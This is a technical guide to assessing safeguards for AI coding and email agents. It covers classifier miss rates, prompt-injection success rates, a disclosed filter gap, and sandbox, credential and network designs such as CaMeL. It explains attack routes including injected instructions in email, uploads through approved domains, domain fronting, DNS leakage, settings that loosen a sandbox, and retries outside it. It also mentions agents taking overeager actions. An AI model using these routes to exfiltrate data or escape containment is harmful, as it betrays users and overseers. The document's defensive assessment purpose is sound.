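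The miss rate also depends heavily on how many mistaken blocks the developer will accept. According to Anthropic, the first stage alone missed 6.6% of overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. In the example, it would catch about 93 of the 100 overeager actions and block about 840 harmless ones. Adding the second stage avoids about 800 mistaken blocks but lets about ten more overeager actions through. This trade is sensible for routine coding, where version control can undo most damage, but would be a bad one for an agent that can delete a company's production database.

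The 83% is also uncertain, because Anthropic had only 52 real overeager actions to test. With about nine misses in 52, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, auto mode missed 5.7%. That figure is more precise because the sample is larger, but it covers a different kind of action that is probably easier to recognize.

Later results from Anthropic are better. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to strengthen the classifier. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never received, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This suggests that the improvement extends beyond the examples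 Anthropic was shown.

Auto mode also stays consistent over long sessions. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate did not change.

One outside test of auto mode found much higher error rates. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios built around four routine jobs, such as clearing out old code branches or restarting a service. The scenarios varied in how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (19.8%).

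Part of the gap arose because auto mode lets some actions skip the classifier. The classifier missed 70.3% of the actions that reached it, which implies that about 51 of the 115 missed actions never did. The rest of the gap probably comes from the test material. Anthropic collected its 52 actions from cases that employees had rejected or that someone had flagged afterwards, so the danger was often visible. The outside test used instructions of varying clarity and an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A Claude model did most of the labeling, with some human checks. Neither miss rate is a reliable estimate for ordinary use, but users who give vague instructions have good reason to expect more misses than Anthropic's figure suggests.

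### Reading an attack success rate

Developers usually report resistance to prompt injection as an attack success rate, which means little without the number of attempts. On Gray Swan's benchmark, for example, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 rose from roughly 0.1% after one attempt to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from earlier failures.

If the attempts were independent, the chance that all 100 failed would be 0.999^100, or 90.5%, so the attacker would succeed at least once 9.5% of the time. The measured rate is lower, even though learning from failed attempts should make it higher.

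A likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that out of 100 test scenarios, 92 are immune and each attempt on one of the other 8 has a 1.25% chance of success. The average success rate on one attempt is 0.1%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker will probably have broken most of the weak ones and none of the immune ones, for an overall success rate of about 5.7%. Attempts on immune scenarios always fail, so the overall rate rises more slowly than the formula predicts.

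For Opus 4.7, rounding could also explain the gap. If "roughly 0.1%" were 0.06%, independent attempts would give 5.8%. Rounding cannot explain the earlier models' results in the table. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
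|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Gray Swan benchmark | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |

Because the formula can be far off, a buyer should ask for measured attack success rates at several numbers of attempts and check whether the rate is still rising when the test ends. For Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 33.6% after 10 attempts to 63% after 100, so a test that stopped at 10 would have missed almost half of the successful attacks.

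The setting matters just as much. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without added safeguards. When the agent used a graphical interface, the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and still 57.1% with them. A company that relied on the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of an agent that operates a desktop.

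### The newest scores

Resistance has improved quickly since then. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, in 129 browser scenarios. On Gray Swan's test of indirect injection, where the instructions arrive through outside material, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser result is encouraging, but the test was small. If the scenarios were independent, zero successes would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

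OpenAI published scores for GPT-6 Sol on October 7, 2026. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. The indirect figure is the relevant one for an agent that reads web pages and email, and it means that 2.87% of indirect attacks worked. Opus 5's rate of 2.0% came from a different test, so the two rates can't be used to rank the models.

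PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio, and still reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. PromptArmor sells research on AI security threats, so it benefits from finding them. However, its benchmark checks for consequences such as stolen data, which measure harm better than whether a model repeats a planted phrase.

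Some tests also show how much filters add to the model's own resistance, but the commissioned test that Trajectory Labs ran provides almost no evidence of this. All 720 attempts against Claude models in auto mode failed, but Anthropic reports that the average success rate was only 0.09% even with auto mode's protections off. If that average covers three models with 720 attempts each, about two attacks succeeded. The test is therefore strong evidence that the models themselves resisted these attacks. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against the older Opus 4.7, so the attacks were not adapted to the models or filters under test.

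A filter's effect is easier to measure in the results for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% when OpenAI's automatic reviewer was on. But that mode also uses a sandbox, so the drop cannot be attributed to the reviewer alone. OpenAI also released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

### Whether prompt injection is "largely solved"

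Based on the Opus 5 results, Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, called it "our least prompt injectable model yet". He is quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection. In a longer version of the post, included in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, Cherny says that the success rate of prompt injection attacks falls to about zero when a well-trained model is combined with injection probes and auto mode. In another post, he wrote that Anthropic had "largely solved the threat of prompt injection in practice".

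Alderson replies that the chart attached to that post shows the opposite. Opus 5 had the best score on it and still failed 2% of the time within 15 attempts. He estimates that an attacker would need about 500 attempts on average. He compares this with timing attacks on AES, a standard form of encryption, which needed hundreds of millions of measurements to recover a key. Manufacturers still redesigned their hardware to stop those attacks.

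Alderson's arithmetic is roughly right, but it combines two different quantities. If attempts are independent, a 2% chance of success within 15 attempts means a 0.135% chance on each attempt, or about 1 in 743. An attacker would therefore need about 743 attempts on average, but would have an even chance of succeeding within about 515, which is probably where the figure of 500 comes from. The odds for a single attempt are somewhat better for the defender than he says.

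The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful here, given the results for earlier models. If a few scenarios are weak and the rest hold, an attacker might succeed within a handful of attempts in a weak scenario but never succeed in a strong one. An attacker can also try many targets at once. At odds of 1 in 743, instructions planted where 10,000 agents read them would succeed about 13 times.

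Cherny could fairly answer that the chart measures only the model, while his claim is about the model plus two filters. The best evidence against that claim is an attack aimed at the filters themselves. According to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026), the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August that he had found an attack on auto mode that works 80% of the time. This does not contradict the 720 failed attempts, which used a fixed set of attacks written for another model, while Rehberger designed his for the product he was attacking. One expert's success does not give a rate for ordinary attackers, but it shows that a skilled attacker can succeed far more often than the "about zero" reported for the test attacks.

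Alderson therefore has the stronger argument on whether a filter can replace a boundary. Cherny's wording is easier to defend as a description of everyday use, where most users never face an expert attacker. Near-zero scores are a good reason to interrupt users less often, but not to give an agent access that would be disastrous if one attack in several hundred succeeded. Willison had already written in March, when auto mode was new, that he trusted a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections far more than an AI-based filter.

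### Eleven months without the biological filters

All of these rates describe what a filter does with the material it receives, so none of them can show where a filter is not running. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors chat with Claude and rate its answers.

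The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many without screening that could stop even a low-skilled person seeking a weapon. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Anthropic thinks one of the vendors could probably have hired someone with bad intentions.

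The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer received a record of the exchanges the classifiers should have stopped. A laboratory that measured its filter by counting blocks and alerts would have seen nothing unusual. Anthropic ran its month-long trial of the improved classifiers on Sonnet 4.5 traffic while the gap was open. The trial's 0.05% refusal rate was a fair measurement of the traffic it covered, but it did not show that other traffic had no protection.

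Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent through the platforms during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the testing group. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served a good or a bad purpose.

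This is reassuring, but the search relied on a filter. The result depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed, and reading flagged transcripts cannot reveal that. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would help only a little, because serious misuse would be rare among 133 million exchanges. Planting known examples of disguised requests among the transcripts and counting how many the model flagged would give a better estimate of how many it misses.

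Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also says the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar problems exist. Its February risk report did not consider the contractor platforms, and the company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

A second failure on the same platforms supports the concern about other gaps. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes.

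Better classifiers would not have prevented either failure. To look for such gaps, a developer can keep a list of every route to its models, including those for contractors, internal tools and evaluations. It can then regularly test each route with a harmless request that the filter should always block. If the request gets an answer, the filter is not running on that route. Separate switches for blocking and logging would also help, since one wrong setting would be less likely to both disable a filter and hide the evidence.

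## Judging a sandbox and its network rules

An assessor has to judge a sandbox mainly by its design, unlike a filter, whose error rates a developer can measure. Five design choices matter most: how strong the isolation is, which files the agent can see, where credentials are stored, which network destinations the agent can reach, and who may grant an exception.

A sandbox's defaults matter as much as its features. On a user's own machine, Claude Code now starts with its classifier-based auto mode on and its sandbox off. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, starts in a sandbox without network access, and automatic review of its requests is optional.

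### Anthropic's three designs

Code that Claude runs in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, runs on the company's servers in a container, which gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network. Anthropic strengthens the container with gVisor, software that intercepts the program's requests to the operating system. The design protects Anthropic's servers and keeps customers' sessions apart, but it gives Claude no lasting workspace and no access to files on the user's computer.

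Claude Code runs on the developer's machine because it needs files there. Its sandbox relies on restrictions built into the operating system, and users still have to judge requests to work outside the sandbox.

Cowork runs code in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system. On the user's computer, the VM can access only the folder the user chose and Claude's settings folder. In the first version, the agent ran inside the VM, and nothing outside could exempt it from these limits. In Claude Code, however, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user can get a command to run without the sandbox.

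Anthropic moved the agent loop and locally installed connectors out of Cowork's VM. The VM still restricts any code the agent runs, but it no longer confines a harmful connector. Anthropic treats connectors like any other software a user might install.

| Product | Boundary | What the agent could damage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | The session's container | No access to the user's own files |
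| Claude Code | Operating-system sandbox, if switched on | The local workspace | Users must understand shell commands |
| Cowork | VM on the user's computer | The shared folder, and whatever connectors can reach | A full VM must start and keep working |

### Strength of isolation

Stronger isolation mainly protects against code that tries to break out through a flaw in the operating system's kernel. An operating-system sandbox and an ordinary container both share the host computer's kernel. gVisor handles most requests that would otherwise go to that kernel, so an attacker would have to defeat gVisor first. A VM has its own kernel, so a flaw there does not directly expose the host. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates the options as follows.

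| Isolation | Strength | Slowdown | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Good | Very low | Low |
| Container | Depends on setup | Low | Medium |
| Container with gVisor | Excellent if set up correctly | Medium to high | Medium |
| VM | Excellent if set up correctly | High | Medium to high |

The slowdown from gVisor depends heavily on the task. Pure calculation takes about as long as it does without gVisor, simple requests to the operating system take about twice as long, and work that constantly opens and closes files can take 10 to 200 times as long. Suppose a set of software tests normally takes 100 seconds, with 95 spent on calculation and 5 on opening and closing files. Under gVisor, it could take between 145 seconds and about 18 minutes. A coding agent that searches thousands of small files would slow down far more than one that analyzes a single spreadsheet.

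VMs can be lighter than the table suggests. Firecracker, a stripped-down VM system, can start a machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 megabytes of extra memory, so a laboratory that hosts its agents could give each session its own VM. The security of a VM depends on the hypervisor (the software that runs it) and on the code that imitates hardware, so VMs are not automatically safer than gVisor.

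A container's strength depends on how its operator sets it up. Anthropic's example of a hardened container removes special system privileges, blocks the network and makes most files read-only. An operator can undo much of this by giving the container access to the Docker socket, the channel that controls the host's containers, which Anthropic warns effectively gives access to the host. Yet Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, a guide to its command-line coding agent, tells users who run the agent inside a container to share that socket if they also want to use the agent's sandbox. The sandboxed commands run in a separate container and need not receive the socket, but the outer container becomes a weak barrier around the agent.

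Putting one boundary inside another can also fail. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that an agent's own sandbox may need system features that a container withholds. The sandbox may then silently fall back to weaker protection or leave secrets in environment variables (settings that programs read when they start) exposed, so a company may have only one working boundary without knowing it.

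Strong isolation also makes an agent harder to watch. This is the first of three problems that Anthropic has disclosed and addressed in its products. Cowork's VM shut out companies' endpoint detection software, which monitors employees' computers for signs of an attack. The isolation was working as intended, so there was no coding error to correct. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs of events afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. The logs can help a company investigate a theft but are unlikely to stop one that takes a few seconds.

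*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the logs OpenAI keeps when its own staff use Codex. They record the user's request, approval decisions, tool results and blocked connections. When endpoint software raises an alert, an AI system uses these logs to work out what the user and the agent were trying to do, then passes its analysis to the security team. Customers don't get this automatically because Codex doesn't export such logs by default.

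### Which files the agent can see

Limits on files and limits on the network depend on each other. As Anthropic explains, an agent that can read private keys and connect anywhere could send the keys to an attacker. An agent that can change any file could tamper with the system to get out of its sandbox and onto the network.

Coding agents often have broad permission to read files. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read credential files unless someone lists them as protected, and Anthropic supplies no built-in list. Sandboxed commands in Cursor, another coding agent, can read the whole file system, according to Cursor's *Terminal*. Google's default sandbox profile for Gemini CLI on macOS also allows broad read access. OpenAI says Codex customers can add rules that make particular files unreadable.

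Letting an agent read files across a computer is convenient because developers' tools store settings and login details in many places. Hiding the folder that holds a developer's login keys, for example, can stop the agent from connecting to a shared code repository. Limiting the agent to the project folder can still expose secrets, because projects often contain files with database passwords or access keys. Anthropic suggests copying only the source files that the agent needs.

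Cowork starts from the opposite position, and the user chooses what to add. A shared folder can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. A symbolic link is a file that redirects to another location. If the software checks the link's location before finding out where it leads, a link inside the shared folder can give the agent access to files outside it.

Limits on where an agent can write prevent damage, but they also have to stop it from planting code that will later run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks changes to its own settings, shell startup files and commands that the version-control program Git runs automatically, even inside the project folder. Codex makes its own configuration folders and the folder that holds Git's records read-only.

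These protections can interfere with ordinary work. In Claude Code, merging two branches of code fails if Git needs to replace a protected file. Claude may then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and a hurried user might approve.

Anthropic also offers a standalone version of the sandbox that can enclose the whole Claude Code process. On Linux, this version lists the files to protect only once, at launch, so the list does not cover a repository that the agent downloads later. Anthropic advises users to review what an unattended session created.

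### Where credentials live

A credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through an attack, a mistake or a model taking a shortcut. Codex's cloud version achieves this by dividing a session into two phases. The setup phase can use the network and the customer's secrets to install software. The system then removes the secrets before starting the agent, which works offline by default. This design is simple and strong, but the agent can't run a test that needs a live password.

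A proxy that replaces placeholders with real credentials lets an agent use a service without seeing the credentials. Google offers this in its hosted agents for Gemini developers. A similar-looking setting lets developers enter a value directly as an environment variable. According to Google's *Environments in managed agents*, this puts the value in the container as plain text, so it isn't hidden from the agent.

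Claude Code can also hide credentials behind placeholders on a user's own machine, though this takes more work. The proxy has to decrypt outgoing traffic to insert the real credential, which requires an experimental setting. On macOS, Claude Code blocks a credential file instead of showing a placeholder copy, so tools that log in with that file stop working in the sandbox. Some requests to Amazon's cloud also fail because the proxy cannot recreate their digital signatures.

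Two defaults in Claude Code's placeholder system could mislead an administrator. A user hides part of a file by writing a pattern that matches the secret, but if the pattern matches nothing, the real file stays readable by default. If the user doesn't list the destinations that may receive a credential, the proxy supplies it to every approved domain. Because reading the configuration isn't enough to confirm that a secret is safe, the assessor should plant a fake secret and try to retrieve it.

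An agent can still misuse a credential it never sees, because the proxy adds the credential to any request the rules allow. Google Cloud's enterprise service sets a further limit by giving sandboxes tokens that work only for the storage folders and skills named in the agent's configuration, according to *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*.

### What an approved destination allows

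A short list of approved domains can still permit data theft. In the second failure Anthropic disclosed, Cowork could upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account because the proxy checked the destination but not whose account would receive the files.

Anthropic now suggests thinking of each entry on its list as a "capability grant", where it had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations, because approving a domain gives the agent every function it can reach there, including those the product never uses. The repaired version checks for the session's own credential and blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's server fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check inside the VM because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

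Cursor's default list has nearly 100 entries, mostly for software packages, programming tools and cloud services. It lets most developers work without further setup. It also includes GitHub and wildcard entries for storage services from Google and Cloudflare, where anyone can open an account. An attacker could try the same approach as in Cowork and supply a key for their own account. Anthropic warns that approving a domain as broad as GitHub's can give attackers a way to steal data.

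OpenAI's example of its internal policy is much shorter. It allows a Microsoft login address and all of OpenAI's subdomains, blocks the text-sharing site Pastebin, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The entry for OpenAI's subdomains is broad, and an attacker might be able to use it in the same way unless another control ties requests to the company's own account.

The word "allowlist" can also be misleading. Several examples in Google's guide to its hosted Gemini agents list a few domains and then add an asterisk, which permits all other traffic. In those examples, the list controls where the proxy adds credentials, but it does not limit where the agent can connect.

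Google's hosted Gemini service allows unrestricted outbound traffic unless the developer adds limits, while its hosted enterprise service has no external network access until the customer approves domains. If a user turns on network access for a local Codex session without enabling the separate network proxy, commands can connect anywhere.

Even a narrow list of approved sites has gaps if the proxy checks only the name of the requested site. In a technique called domain fronting, a request shows the proxy the name of an approved site but contains the name of a different one inside the encryption, and a hosting service shared by both sites delivers it to the second. A proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic can catch this, but the operator must install and manage its certificate in every sandbox. Looking up a site's address can also leak data, because an attacker can encode stolen text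 in the name being looked up. NVIDIA recommends sending these lookups only to trusted servers.

Network rules also stop useful programs from working. In Claude Code's sandbox, most database programs cannot connect even to an approved address, because they do not use the proxy. Docker commands do not work in the sandbox. Anthropic's remedy is to run chosen commands outside the sandbox, where they have the user's full access, so each exception reduces what the sandbox protects.

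Teams can make it easier to notice when a sandbox's list of allowed domains gradually grows. The University of Cambridge starts its developers with a small list for each project and keeps it with the project's code. Anyone who wants to add a domain has to propose a change that a colleague can see. This takes longer than clicking "allow", but it leaves a record of what the sandbox can reach.

### Who may grant an exception

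Asking a person to approve each action proved to be a weak control. Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue within weeks of Claude Code's launch. In a later Anthropic test, paid testers let most of the planted dangerous commands through. That result is better evidence of carelessness than the 93% approval rate alone, since most requests from a useful agent should be harmless.

The sandbox cuts approval prompts by 84%, so a user who would have seen 100 now sees about 16. This figure measures convenience, not whether users judge the remaining requests better. Those probably include many of the riskier requests, which are more likely to involve leaving the sandbox. If users still approved 93% of requests, about 15 of the 16 would go ahead.

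Exceptions also differ in how much access they give and for how long. When a command fails in Gemini CLI's sandbox, the agent can request access to a particular folder or the network, and approval covers only that run. Cursor lets users run the failed command without restrictions, and they can also approve it for all future use. Google's approach interrupts people more often but grants less access each time.

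Claude Code can retry a failed command outside the sandbox. In its ordinary mode, the user decides whether to allow the retry. In auto mode, a classifier decides, and in the mode that skips permission prompts, the retry runs without review. That last mode also lets sandboxed commands connect to unapproved domains, unless someone has locked the list of approved ones.

An approval rule meant to save time can let a command run outside the sandbox without review. If a user has approved every use of curl, a common program for sending data over the web, the rule also approves curl's retries outside the sandbox. Anthropic provides a strict setting that turns off these retries.

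The internal rules that OpenAI shows as examples let some commands run outside the sandbox without approval, including "get" commands for Kubernetes, a system that manages groups of servers. OpenAI describes this as resource inspection for debugging. But as written, the rule would also match a read-only command that retrieves stored passwords, if the developer's account can read them.

In the third failure Anthropic disclosed, Claude Code processed a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so the project's author could bypass the user's decision. Anthropic has fixed the order and advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration as cautiously as a request from the internet.

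A related weakness lasted longer, until version 2.1.285 of Claude Code. A project's settings could turn unsandboxed retries back on after the user had turned them off in their own settings. This meant a downloaded project could loosen a restriction meant to protect the user from that project.

Companies can take some of these decisions away from individual users. In Claude Code, administrators can require the sandbox, block retries outside it, and stop the program from starting if the sandbox is unavailable. But developers can still exempt commands or make more folders writable in their own settings, and Anthropic gives administrators no way to lock either setting. OpenAI requires its own staff to use one of two sandbox modes, and they cannot override the requirement. Devin, another coding agent, has a command-line sandbox that is optional by default, but administrators can make it mandatory.

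### Protections that customers must switch on

The table compares the products' main defaults. In most of them, the customer can change these settings.

| Product | Sandbox by default | Network by default | What the customer should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on a user's machine | Off | If the sandbox is on, new domains need approval | Turn on the sandbox, protect credentials and block unsandboxed fallback |
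| Claude Code in the cloud | On, in a VM | Anthropic's approved list | Whether the work needs every domain on the list |
| Cowork | On, in a VM | Short approved list | Which folders and connectors the user adds |
| Codex on a user's machine | On | Off | Enable the proxy as well if commands need the network |
| Codex in the cloud | On, in a container | Off once the agent starts | Limit the domains if the agent needs internet access |
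| Gemini CLI | Off | Open in the default macOS sandbox | Turn on the sandbox and choose a stricter profile |
| Google's hosted Gemini agents | On | Unrestricted | Add a list without a catch-all asterisk |
| Google Cloud's enterprise agents | On | Off | Approve only necessary domains |
| Cursor | On | Built-in list of nearly 100 entries | Shorten the list |

Claude Code and Codex balance filtering and containment differently. Anthropic has put more engineering into containment than into human approval, but Claude Code's default protection on a user's machine is a filter without a sandbox. The company describes auto mode as one layer of defense inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one".

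There are practical reasons for leaving Claude Code's sandbox off. It breaks some common tools, and on Windows it runs only after the user installs a Linux environment. Sandboxing directly on Windows is possible, since Codex has its own Windows sandbox. Leaving the sandbox off makes Claude Code easier to start using, but it leaves customers to add the control that would limit the damage if the classifier missed something.

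Developers who build their own agents may have even more to set up. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* tells customers to run agents' work in isolated environments such as VMs, separate users who must not share data, and allow traffic only to approved addresses. However good this advice is, it does not protect customers who ignore it.

### Why the custom parts failed

Anthropic reports that the established isolation tools worked but the components it built itself failed. The hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp (a Linux feature that restricts what programs can ask the kernel to do) had already faced years of attacks. Anthropic's own components included the faulty proxy in Cowork and the startup code that read settings too early.

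The explanation is plausible because a widely used tool gets tested by far more people than a proxy written for one product, though this evidence comes from one company and established tools have flaws too. Claude Code's release history fits the pattern. Before version 2.1.284, its proxy connected to whatever address an approved domain name pointed to, including private services on the user's computer.

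Developers cannot avoid custom code entirely. A standard proxy can check that a request is going to Anthropic, but someone has to specify which account belongs to the session. Anthropic repaired Cowork by adding another custom proxy inside the VM. The company says only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would still work if the agent gained full control of the VM. An assessor should ask whether the new check would still work too.

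None of the three failures involved code breaking out of its isolation, so spending more on stronger VMs would not have prevented them. Testing the proxy, the startup sequence and the logs would have been a better use of the money. When Anthropic announced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025, it wrote that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". It now states more accurately in its documentation that sandboxing reduces risk but is not a complete boundary.

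### Checks for an assessor

Most of these checks need a running agent and a harmless test. The agent should run the test commands itself, because commands that a user types directly can run outside the sandbox, as they usually do in Claude Code.

| Check | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| The boundary is on | The share of sessions that ran inside it, and a test in which the agent stops if the sandbox cannot start |
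| It covers every tool | A list of file tools, connectors and helper programs inside and outside the boundary, with a test of each |
| Secrets stay out of reach | Fake credentials in the home folder, the project and the environment variables, none of which the agent can retrieve |
| Approved domains permit only the intended functions | An attempted upload with another account's key, which the proxy rejects |
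| Traffic cannot avoid the proxy | Failed attempts to connect directly, use domain fronting or send data through address lookups |
| Untrusted projects cannot weaken the rules | A test project with a harmless startup command and looser settings, neither of which takes effect before the user trusts it |
| Exceptions stay narrow | A log of who or what approved each one, what access it gave and when it expired |
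| Security staff can see violations | The time from a planted violation to an alert that a person reads |
| Someone has attacked the custom parts | An outside test of the proxy and startup code, with evidence that the developer fixed the flaws |

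## Judging how an agent's permissions are divided

A sandbox cannot keep an email assistant from misusing the mailbox, because the assistant needs the mailbox to do its job. Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarize the morning's messages and send the summary to a manager. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the user's password-reset emails to an outside address. The assistant can obey it just by reading and sending mail, which the sandbox has to allow. The developer can still decide which parts of the system may combine these abilities, and whose text may influence their use.

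### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The email assistant has all three. Willison doubts that products that detect injections can solve the problem, and concludes that people who connect their own tools to a model can stay safe only by avoiding the combination.

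Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this advice into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. A task that needs all three requires supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes, so it covers an injected instruction to delete a user's inbox even if no data is sent out.

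The assistant loses something different with each property:

- **Without untrusted content**, it reads only messages from senders the user trusts. It can still answer colleagues, but it ignores new customers and job applicants. An attacker who takes over a colleague's account can still reach it.
- **Without private data**, it cannot open the real inbox. Meta's example is an assistant running in a test environment, which is safe but no use to someone who wants their mail summarized.
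- **Without free outbound communication**, it reads everything but writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. The summary still reaches the manager, while replies to strangers have to wait.

Restricting outbound communication usually has the smallest downside, but it takes more than limiting an agent's ability to send messages. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let its agent email the user's own inbox without approval, which looks harmless. In May 2026, Willison described an attack using those emails in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. An agent compromised by prompt injection could include an external image in the email, and when the user opened it, the request for the image could send the attacker a working download link for the user's files.

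Meta also acknowledges that the rule does not prevent an agent's mistakes or false statements, and that an assistant with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, it could send phishing messages from the user's address, unless the developer counts the mail account as a sensitive system. The rule allows an agent's permissions to change during a session. Meta suggests that an agent could browse the web first and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal data.

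### Two models, only one of which reads the mail

The Rule of Two treats the agent as a single unit. A design that Willison proposed in April 2023 splits it in two. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads the mail. A quarantined model reads the mail but has no tools. Ordinary software passes results between them under placeholder names, so the summary task would run like this:

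1. The privileged model calls the mail tool, and the software stores the messages as "emails-1".
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of "emails-1". The quarantined model writes it, and the software stores it as "summary-1".
3. The privileged model tells the mail tool to send "summary-1" to the manager, whose address came from the user.

The stranger's instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot forward anything. The design therefore guarantees that text in the mail cannot add a step or choose a tool, provided that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy and the software never shows the privileged model the contents of a placeholder.

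A hostile message can still make the summary false or empty. The danger is greater when an important detail comes from the mail, as when the user says, "Send Bob the document he asked for; his address is in his message." An attacker whose text reaches the quarantined model can make it return a different address. The privileged model then follows the correct plan and sends the document to the attacker. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits researchers at Google DeepMind with finding this flaw in his design.

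### CaMeL and the origin of each value

CaMeL, the DeepMind researchers' system, keeps the two models and also tracks where each value came from. The privileged model writes the whole plan in advance as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The interpreter that runs the program attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the tags record a value's sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call and the tags on its arguments, then allows or denies it.

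In Bob's case, the interpreter has a record that the address came from an email. Under a policy that requires a trusted recipient, the system can send the document if the user has already approved the address, and ask the user first if not.

CaMeL makes two guarantees. The first, called control-flow integrity, is that untrusted text cannot introduce an action that the program does not contain. The second is that no tool call can break the policies. Both depend on a trustworthy request, and the second also depends on correct policies and an interpreter that tracks every dependency. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the existing interpreter can miss some dependencies. For example, if a program chooses between two recipients based on an email's contents, the chosen address may keep its trusted tag even though the email determined the choice.

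An attacker can also exploit legitimate choices in the plan. If the program forwards urgent messages to an engineer, a stranger can make a message look urgent. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering.

The guarantees can also fail when several agents work together, even if each one runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with one agent that read a database, one that sent messages, and a coordinator. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack. The researchers planted an instruction in the database, and the coordinator copied it, along with the summary, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the coordinator as a trusted user, so it wrote a new plan that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions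 and data between agents through separate channels.

### The tasks CaMeL loses

Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured how much CaMeL hinders recent models on harmless tasks. They used 112 industrial maintenance tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark and a version of AgentDojo's 97 office tasks that divides the tools among several agents. The table gives the share of harmless tasks completed when every agent ran CaMeL.

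| Test and model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| AssetOpsBench, GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| AssetOpsBench, Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| Divided AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Divided AgentDojo, Claude Fable 5, 45 tasks it did not refuse | 91.1% | 84.4% |
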